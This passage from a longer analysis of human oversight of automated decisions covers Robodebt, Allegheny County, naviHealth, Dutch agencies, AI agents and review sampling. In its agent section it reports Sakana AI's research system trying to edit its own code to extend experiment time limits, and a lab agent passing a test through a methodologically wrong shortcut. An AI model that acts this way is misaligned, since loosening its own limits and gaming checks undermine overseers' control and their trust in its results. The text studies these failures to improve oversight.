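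The framework is useful mainly because it discourages deployers from fixing one thing and declaring the problem solved. A developer could have removed the green warning in an afternoon, but the counsellors would still have had only about five minutes per interview. But the framework is based on one system in one country, so the balance between its four parts may differ in a hospital or a bank.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

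The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and recommends next steps for officials to consider. According to the campaign group Privacy International, the tool's training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions, and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

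This is the same imbalance as in Poland. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that the programme was meant to save staff time, so they could work on cases instead of searching for the next one to consider. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that the government described the tool as rules-based rather than AI and said that a person remained responsible for each decision. This answers the objection that a computer is deciding by itself, but not the objection that the person finds it easier to agree with the tool.

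Knowing how often officials reject the recommendations would help settle the matter, but outsiders have had trouble getting information about the tool. ICO's *Home Office* (2024), the regulator's decision on a freedom of information request, allowed the department to withhold some details to protect the operation of immigration controls. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) records the complaint it made to the same regulator in August 2025 about the department's recommendation tools.

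### naviHealth's target for agreement

naviHealth, a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1 percent. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal.

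Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 15 days. One percent of those 300 days is three days, so if a single patient needs four more days than predicted, the case manager misses the target unless another patient leaves early. The target may therefore keep the case manager from overruling a prediction, even for a patient they know well.

UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It described the prediction as a guide to the care a patient may need, and said it bases coverage on the terms of the patient's plan and the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients' families sued the company in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed.

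Both sides could be partly right. A company can leave the formal decision to a doctor while putting heavy pressure on the staff who prepare the case. The doctor may then rarely see a reason to depart from the prediction.

### Allegheny County, where staff rejected wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. For the highest-risk calls, staff need a supervisor's approval not to open an investigation.

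A technical fault made the tool show the wrong score for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced it, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

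So people sometimes override the system even when procedure makes it harder. The study can't establish why these staff did better than the Polish counsellors, but the information they had may have helped. They had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, and they could look up the family's records themselves. If a score seemed too low for a family with a long history of reports, they could compare it with what they had heard and read. The Polish counsellors had the interview, but most of what they learned in it either went into the algorithm or had no place on the form.

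The supervisor may have helped too. Asking for approval takes time, but it lets the worker discuss the case with someone who then shares responsibility for the decision. A worker who types a justification that goes to a ministry gets neither the discussion nor the shared responsibility.

Screeners also had less reason to accept the score by default. Saxena and Guha note that child welfare agencies face public criticism both for harming children by removing them from their parents and for failing to protect them. A screener who accepts a wrong score could be blamed for either. In the payoff example, this risk would make accepting less attractive, perhaps by enough to make overriding the better choice.

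Later research makes this case look less successful. Kawakami and colleagues (2022), whose findings Saxena and Guha summarise, found that the screeners had been told very little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. The screeners had even turned learning about it into a kind of group game. Kawakami and colleagues also found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much workers relied on the tool, so even here their authority to overrule it was not secure in practice.

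Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9 percentage points with the workers' decisions and would have been 20 with the tool alone. The county called this analysis hypothetical and said that staff could always override the tool. The smaller gap doesn't prove that each override was correct, but the workers had enough practical authority to change the overall results, unlike the Polish counsellors, who had no visible effect on theirs.

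### The moral crumple zone

Fear of blame makes people reluctant to override the system, but going along with it does not always protect them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be held responsible for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

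One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, which were the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish points to the role of automation, which had reduced pilots' practice at flying by hand but still required them to take over when flying was hardest.

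An office worker whose name is on an automated decision could also be blamed for it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules let agencies and their suppliers escape accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. A deployer that says a person is responsible for every decision has somebody to blame, whether or not that person could have decided otherwise.

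But the idea can also excuse real negligence, because anyone who works with an automated system could say that it made them inattentive. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

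She looks like a crumple zone in one respect, since the company that designed her job faced no criminal charge. But her main job was to watch the road, and she could have put the phone away. Uber's failures don't excuse hers, because blaming the company more doesn't require blaming her less.

Sterz and colleagues give three conditions for moral responsibility: causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who has two minutes for a 12-minute check and can't see the evidence fails at least one of them, and the organisation that set up the job deserves most of the blame. A reviewer who has time, evidence and a working override but approves files without reading them meets all three conditions.

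The Cigna doctors fall somewhere in between. They had little freedom to review each claim properly, but they could still have declined to sign as though they had reviewed it.

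## How discretion moves from frontline staff to system designers

Cigna estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year if it added one nerve test to its PXDX list. Doctors would have signed the denials, but whoever put the test on the list would have made the decision. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described a similar shift in Dutch government agencies. As computers took over more of the work, discretion moved from the frontline workers Lipsky had studied to the people who designed the systems.

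### From case managers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three types of office by how far staff are involved in individual cases.

| Type of office | Who decides an ordinary case | Key staff | Discretion the rules leave to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official | Case managers | Ample |
| Screen-level | An official working through a computer | Production managers | Little |
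| System-level | The computer | System designers | None |

The Dutch student grants office went through all three stages. Its officials once decided for themselves which students were gifted and poor enough for a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the department head saw a student arrive by car, he decided the student could pay for his own education.

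The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. From about 1996 the clerks' jobs began to disappear too, as students entered their own data.

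The officials who pressed the button in the early 1980s had much the same job as many people who now review AI outputs. There is some evidence that this middle stage, the screen-level office, is the worst of the three. Bovens and Zouridis cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that decisions were legally much sounder when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because staff relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest, in a footnote, that the screen-level office may be only the "third-best option". One study isn't enough to establish that, but it is a reason to doubt that keeping a person at the screen is always the cautious choice.

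One advantage of full automation is that an official's observations, such as seeing through the window that a student has a car, can't influence the decision. But the system also ignores circumstances that its designers left out. Since 1990, Dutch speed cameras have sent data to a central agency that issues fixed fines. Drivers could previously get a fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign was missing, but the law did not permit this under the new system. *Digital discretion*, a literature review, similarly suggests that moving discretion into computer systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

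Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that make thousands of legal decisions, especially under laws with an if-then structure, and do not extend it to teaching or nursing. Many decisions of this kind are automated. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90 percent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns.

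### How one rule decides thousands of cases

When a law makes a benefit depend on income, the designers of the software must decide which payments count, over what period, and where the program will find them. Their decisions apply to every case. The designers of the student grants system, for example, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. The software applied this mistake to every student it covered, whereas an official who misread the rules would have got only their own cases wrong.

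A claimant who earns £900 every four weeks goes over a £1,500 monthly limit when two paydays fall in the same month. People paid every four weeks have 13 paydays a year, so this happens about once a year. If an office has 10,000 claimants with similar wages, a program that adds up payments by calendar month will wrongly refuse about 10,000 payments a year, while a caseworker with 200 such claimants who made the same mistake would wrongly refuse about 200.

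The designer may not have noticed making a choice, because the database might already have had a field for monthly income. Other agencies can then copy the mistake. Zouridis and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority enters its figure for a person's income into a national database, which other public bodies use to decide means-tested benefits. If that figure is wrong, officials in those bodies may apply their own rules correctly and still reach the wrong decision.

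### What Robodebt removed

Staff at Australia's Department of Human Services used to investigate suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. The department compared the earnings that employers reported to the tax office with those that recipients had declared, and picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. According to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), a compliance officer then checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed payment records.

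The government's 2015 budget included a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 for each year, more than 14 times as many as staff had been investigating. The department could reach the predicted savings only by removing staff from most cases.

Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not respond, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which this average exceeded what the person could earn without losing any of their benefit.

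Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income while she was on them. If her employer reported A$13,000 for the whole year, the system would divide it by 26 and treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. She could then get a bill for benefits she was entitled to, because Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The averaging rule works for people with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income is not steady.

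The designers also decided what would happen when people did not reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Some had moved since they claimed benefits, and the department's website had told recipients to keep their payslips for only six months, although the scheme went back about five years. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded that if the pilot's results held at full scale, 60 percent of the planned cases would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

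Replying did not necessarily help. Some people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without knowing that the system would average it and raise a debt.

Staff who might have noticed these errors had little chance to correct them. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. A whistleblower said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. The department dismissed these claims as incorrect but introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

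In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Cases that a person handled

Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, lists a manual version among Robodebt's early forms. In 2015, staff rather than software carried out the interventions, and they still used the tax data to raise a debt when someone did not respond. The projection of 60 percent came from this pilot period, before the online system existed. The lack of a human in the loop therefore does not fully explain why the scheme failed.

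So having a person handle the case did little good if that person had to apply the averaging rule. Under the old process, officers protected recipients by finding out what they had really earned before raising a debt. A deployer that wants to restore that protection has to let staff investigate earnings again, which takes far longer than approving a result.

The audit of MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, is more favourable to human review. Fraud findings were wrong 93 percent of the time when the system decided alone, and 44 percent of the time when a reviewer took part. If the reviewers accounted for much of that difference, they must have been able to reject some of the system's findings.

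Many findings were still wrong, perhaps because reviewers saw a case only after the software had flagged it and sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant never saw the questionnaire, the reviewer would have had a suspicious file and no explanation. As in Robodebt, the designers had decided that the agency could proceed against people who did not reply.

Laws passed after Robodebt have not fully solved the problem. In 2022, Australia introduced rules that gave officials discretion and were meant to ensure that jobseekers would not lose payments without a person considering their circumstances. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* reports the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that, between April 2022 and July 2024, an IT error led a government system to cancel payments in 964 cases before officials could use that discretion.

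### Ministers and senior officials as designers

Bovens and Zouridis expected system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts to gain the discretion that frontline staff lost. Zouridis and colleagues added data analysts in 2020, and thought that IT engineers' discretion had probably grown since 2000. But in the case of Robodebt, departmental employees conceived the scheme, a minister approved its development, and Cabinet adopted it. Programmers did not come up with its central rule, income averaging, on their own initiative. In-house lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, and falsely said that the department would not change how it assessed income.

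Politicians and senior administrators also made decisive choices about Poland's profiling algorithm. Polish job centres had been part of local government since 2000, so the labour ministry could not directly tell counsellors whom to help. But it could propose laws and develop the software they used.

The ministry had a reason to use that power. Before the reform, the groups with legal priority for help made up around 90 percent of unemployed people, yet in 2011 fewer than 13 percent received a place on an employment programme. This left counsellors a great deal of choice over who got one. Profiling let the ministry redefine the target groups and regain some control over the places without paying for more of them.

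The finished algorithm differed from the law in ways that affected people's social and employment rights. Some differences are unavoidable when programmers turn a legal text into code, but these went much further. The ministry and the employment services, rather than the technical staff, bore much of the responsibility.

Who can correct a bad rule depends on where it came from. If a programmer has misread the law, a counsellor can report the fault and the programmer can fix it. If the ministry wanted the rule, the programmer has no authority to change it, and the counsellor's report is a complaint about policy. Poland and Robodebt are only two cases, and both used fairly simple rules that a minister could understand. Technical staff may have more influence over a machine-learning system, because officials find it harder to see what they are approving.

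The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed something similar two decades earlier. Publishing the rules would help outsiders find bad ones, regardless of who chose them.

### Whether AI can widen frontline discretion

In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that AI redistributes discretion across an organisation and can give frontline staff more of it rather than less. Managers often restrict discretion because decisions that vary from case to case are hard to audit. If an AI system records the information and reasoning behind a decision, managers can check the decision afterwards and have less need to restrict discretion beforehand. Goldsmith and Yang call the result "accountable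 discretion".

One example is SALER, an early-warning system in the Spanish region of Valencia that looks for financial irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants use its alerts as a starting point and decide for themselves how to interpret them. Because the system does the routine searching, staff can spend their time on the cases that need judgment. Generative AI could extend this to officials with no technical training by letting them question a dataset in ordinary language.

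The argument is plausible but mainly conceptual, and its cases illustrate it rather than test it. It also depends on staff keeping the time that AI saves. If an office cuts posts instead, it will have fewer people to exercise judgment, however much discretion they have on paper. The records may also omit the most important information. Goldsmith and Yang themselves cite a Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) of a computer system for allocating subsidies. The system recorded what staff decided but not how much discretion they had used.

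The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of work. Bovens and Zouridis studied agencies that apply detailed rules to huge numbers of similar cases, while an investigator following up a SALER alert handles a few unusual ones. One department could do both, giving its clerks less discretion and its investigators more.

### Delegating the method to an AI agent

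Robodebt's designers chose a rule in advance, and the system applied it to everyone. An outsider who obtained the rule could have worked out who would get a wrong bill. When someone gives a task to an AI agent, by contrast, perhaps nobody has chosen the method in advance, and the agent may use a different one next time.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe using an AI agent as delegating discretion as well as action. The user gives the agent a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan and carries it out using tools such as a web browser or a database. Something can go wrong at each step. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". In one of their examples, the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating scientific research in 2024 and set time limits on its experiments. When experiments ran over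 the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A correct result can hide a bad method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose researchers were testing how well agents did ordinary laboratory tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer was within the permitted margin of error and the agent passed the test.

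The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. One called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. A reviewer who checked only outputs would have approved the work and trusted the agent more the next time.

Checking the method can take longer than doing the task. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two birth cities of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about half an hour to read them all to check an answer of two city names.

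Experts can sometimes find a quicker check. In another task, an agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly alternates its left and right front legs, so a researcher plotted the movements of both. If the two lines did not alternate, he knew something was wrong. Only someone who knows how flies walk would think of this check, and it doesn't catch every error. For example, some programming languages number the first item in a list as zero and others as one. An agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look reasonable.

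This was a single laboratory, and its researchers were looking for faults. Office workers using an agent for their work would probably find fewer.

### How software developers oversee agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who used agents for their work. These developers should be among the people best placed to oversee an agent, since most had at least seven years of programming experience and worked for well-resourced organisations. They oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

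The developers rarely watched agents work. Most never actively looked at an agent's reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. This was partly sensible, because they broke large tasks into small ones that the agent could finish quickly, so they could wait and check each result. The approach would offer less protection if they gave the agent longer tasks.

Reviewing the results was hard too. The agents produced a lot of code, which developers found harder to understand than their own. One developer spent quite a while working out how to make a very small change, such as a different font size. When developers asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

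So the developers took shortcuts. Some assumed that if the agent's plan was good, the agent had followed it. Others treated passing the tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The agent in the fly experiment passed its test, so it would have got past both checks if its plan had described the right method.

The developers' care varied with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. Some spent a long time configuring their agents, while others kept the default settings. One could not choose the settings because another team had set up the agent.

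Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The study can't show how common these habits are, or how many errors go uncaught because of them. But if experienced programmers leave the defaults alone, a benefits officer with no technical training is unlikely to change them.

### Approval fatigue

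Many agents ask for permission before they take certain actions. This appears to put the user in control, but each request can be hard to judge. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, the user has to understand the proposed action, remember what the agent has already done, and foresee what might go wrong, while trying to finish their own work. Clicking to approve is much easier, and after many harmless requests approval fatigue sets in.

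Passi and Singh list four things that overseers need: knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of what it is doing, control over it, and the ability to intervene in time. They suggest that developers still rely on confirmation prompts because adding one is often easier than designing a clear account of the agent's work. Users therefore get opportunities to intervene without the information that would help them decide when to.

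Approval fatigue may also have lasting effects. Besides a loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so if that feedback comes from people who have stopped checking, training could reinforce the behaviour they missed. Their position paper argues for this risk but does not measure it.

Fewer requests would reduce the fatigue. Suppose an employee gives an agent ten tasks a day, the agent asks for approval 30 times per task, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking all 300 requests would take ten hours. If the agent asked only before sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file, it might ask three times per task, and the checks would take one hour.

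The employee could then do the checks properly, but would see less of the agent's work. An agent that used the wrong income figure at the start of a task would ask for approval only when it was ready to send the refusal letter. The letter would look fine, so the employee would approve it unless they traced the figure back to its source.

### Who sets the reviewer's workload

Whoever chooses the default for approval requests therefore decides whether the employee has one hour of checking to do or ten. A threshold has the same effect in a benefits office. Suppose the office's two reviewers can properly check 60 claims a day, and the system flags claims where the declared income differs from the tax record by more than a set amount. A £200 threshold might send them 60 claims a day, while a £50 threshold might send 300, of which they could properly check only one in five.

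With the lower threshold, the reviewers would have to rush or skip most of the claims, including some with large differences that they would otherwise have checked properly. A manager might still choose it because it looks more careful. With the higher threshold, nobody would check the smaller differences, but the office would know which claims it was leaving out.

In a large agency, a small change to its rules can create a lot of work. The Dutch tax authority uses fraud-risk rules to pick out about 10 percent of returns for officials to handle. If the rules picked out 11 percent, officials would have another 110,000 returns to handle each year. At six minutes each, that is 11,000 hours of work.

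The person who makes such a choice often doesn't have to do the checking. A developer may set the default, a manager may leave it unchanged, and the reviewer may see only a growing queue. If the reviewer falls behind, the obvious explanation is that the reviewer is slow. Robodebt's managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. By those measures the scheme did very well in 2016. Senior managers reported record numbers of reviews to the minister but left out their staff's concerns.

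## Ways to get more from limited review capacity

The benefits office has two reviewers, who can properly check 60 of its 300 drafts a day. Checking them all would take ten reviewers. An office that can't hire eight more people can still choose which drafts to check, measure how many errors its reviewers miss, and change the job so that they miss fewer.

### Sending people the uncertain or high-stakes cases

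The obvious way to choose is triage, in which the office sends out drafts with a high confidence score and passes the rest to a person. Suppose the 60 drafts with the lowest scores contain ten of the day's 15 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors in the drafts they read would stop eight a day, compared with 2.4 if they picked drafts at random.

The other five errors are in drafts with high scores, so nobody reviews them. They may be the worst ones, because errors in high-scoring drafts are often systematic. For example, a program might count two four-weekly paydays in the same month. Its arithmetic would be correct and every figure would be in the file, so the draft may well get a high score. The program could wrongly refuse everyone paid that way without any of their cases reaching a reviewer, and the office would have no evidence of a problem.

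An office can instead sort cases by how much a mistake would hurt. If one draft in five is a refusal, the reviewers could check all 60 refusals and send out the approvals unchecked. Unless refusals are wrong more often than approvals, this still stops only 2.4 errors a day, but each one would have left a claimant without money. Wrong approvals can also hurt people if the office later demands the overpayment back.

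Reviewers who don't have time to check everything choose for themselves what to check. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything. When they realized they couldn't finish, they switched to subsets where they expected the AI to do worst, such as answers with no marks or full marks. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. One looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more than the others in the group. The workshops recorded how graders felt about the work, not how many wrong marks they found, so the results can't show which strategy works best.

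### What a random sample can show

Random sampling gives reviewers some of the confident drafts that triage would skip, because every draft is equally likely to be selected. Software should draw the sample, since reviewers who choose their own cases may drift towards easy ones.

If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with an error-free sample. That rate is about 3 percent for 100 outputs and 0.6 percent for 500, or roughly three divided by the sample size. An office that finds no errors in 100 drafts could therefore still be sending out nine wrong decisions a day.

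Small samples are also slow to reveal errors. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a weekly sample of 20 has about a 33 percent chance of containing an error. Over eight weeks, the chance of sampling at least one rises to 96 percent, but by then the office has sent out 12,000 decisions, 240 of them wrong.

All of this assumes the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, as the doctors checking AI-drafted messages did at best, the weekly sample has a one in eight chance of revealing an error, and a clean sample of 100 could still occur with an error rate of about 9 percent. So sampled cases deserve the slowest and most careful check the office can manage.

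Random sampling helps the office estimate its error rate, though it stops few errors by itself. If the office spends ten of its 60 daily checks on random drafts, it will check 200 in a month of 20 working days. About ten will be wrong, and the reviewers will find eight of them. The office would then estimate the rate at 4 percent, with a margin of about three points either way. This estimate is rough, but much closer to the true 5 percent than the 0.8 percent the office would get from corrections alone.

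### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health start a pilot in which an AI system issues first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives Nolla Health's account of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
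|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | – |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

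With this many patients, the pilot can rule out only fairly common harms. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing a case among 500 patients would be about 39 percent. The company chose acne partly because doctors understand it well and the risk is low, so the pilot does not have to establish safety from scratch. The company's medical adviser says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

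The agreement target is less strict than it looks. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet it, but that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 2 to 11 percent. If the doctors see the AI's prescription before making up their own minds, they will sometimes agree out of deference.

In the third stage, the check is stronger when the service is busier. With 200 prescriptions a month, a 10 percent sample is 20 cases, so if 2 percent of prescriptions were wrong, the doctor would have a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription that month. With 2,000 prescriptions, the chance would be 98 percent. Checking a minimum of 150 prescriptions a month would keep the chance at about 95 percent or higher for any service that writes more than that. Reviewing every side effect helps, but a misdiagnosed patient who never complains would show up only in the sample.

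The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written before Nolla's pilot began, warned of human review becoming "episodic rather than continuous". That is a loss if the continuous review was effective. But a doctor who studies 20 cases carefully learns more than one who clicks through 200. It is also better to say openly that nobody checks the other 180.

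Who does the reviewing matters more. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, though state-vetted auditors can see de-identified records. This creates a conflict of interest because the company gains if the reviews go well. The same conflict arose in an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Its first five months of results generally matched physicians' judgment, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has started an independent review.

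### Planting known errors

A deployer can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Someone invents a claimant, drafts a decision with a wrong income figure or the wrong rule, and puts it in the queue. If each of the office's two reviewers gets one such draft a day, that makes 40 a month and takes 24 minutes a day. If they catch 32, their estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a plausible range of about 64 to 91 percent. The office can then use this rate to correct its other figures. For example, if reviewers find errors in 4 percent of a random sample of drafts, the true error rate is probably about 5 percent.

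Planting errors also makes them less rare, so reviewers keep expecting them. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The experiments by Wolfe and colleagues with bursts of frequent targets support this, though false alarms may rise too.

The weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. An office that doesn't know about the four-weekly pay problem won't plant it, and its reviewers could score 100 percent while missing every real case of it. Errors found on appeal are a better source than ones the manager thinks up. The office should also not punish people for low scores, or reviewers will concentrate on spotting which claimants are invented.

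### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who write down their own answer first have something to compare the AI's with, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. It did not help participants in the heart-sound trial catch errors. But Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that designs that made people think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance, although people liked the most effective designs least.

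Judging first also uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. Deciding a claim by hand takes 18 minutes, so the two reviewers could cover 40 drafts a day this way instead of 60. In a quicker version, reviewers first work out only the figure that matters most, such as the claimant's income. The full version makes most sense for the random sample, whose purpose is to get independent answers. For ten sampled drafts, it would take an extra hour a day.

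### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96 percent. But every draft then uses two checks, so the office could cover only 30 drafts a day and would stop 1.4 errors instead of 2.4. When review capacity is short, a second review of the same draft is usually a waste unless one missed error would do serious harm.

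Two reviewers are also likely to miss some of the same errors, since both see the same persuasive output. Each may check less carefully because the other is there. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example of AI in hiring and found that having two designated overseers created a risk that neither would feel responsible.

A second reviewer can be more useful for estimating the total number of errors. Suppose two people separately check the same 200 drafts. One finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four errors are on both lists. The second person found half of the errors the first person found, which suggests that their six are about half of the total. The total would then be about 12, so both people missed about two. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

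The legal scholar Johann Laux makes a more general proposal in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Democracies limit terms of office, require officials to give reasons and let courts overturn decisions, so that they do not have to rely on officials being competent and honest. Laux argues that AI oversight should treat overseers with the same suspicion. His six principles for doing so include justifying decisions, making them collectively and giving overseers mandates that expire.

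These principles are a better starting point than assuming reviewers will do their job because a policy says so. But they come from democratic theory rather than from tests on reviewers, and they can conflict in a small team. Rotating people out of the job stops them settling into bad habits, but also removes them just as they have learned how the system fails. Requiring reasons only for overrides would recreate the pressure to agree with the system that Polish counsellors faced.

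### Better interfaces and better jobs

Reviewing AI outputs all day is dull, and people do dull work badly. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant on a university statistics course. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week between the assistant and the course's 159 students. The assistant had 2,493 interactions over the term, so the tutors skipped most of them.

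The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. To help, in week nine the researchers let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other and message students. They also gave tutors comments on their feedback and used that feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing most, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. They still doubted that their work mattered, probably because the researchers had updated the assistant only once. They also judged by different standards. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody has to decide what the assistant should do.

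The tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study did not measure whether they caught more errors. The most popular feature, a filter, might have made their coverage worse by letting them concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating. A deployer that offers such a filter also needs reviewers to check a random sample of conversations.

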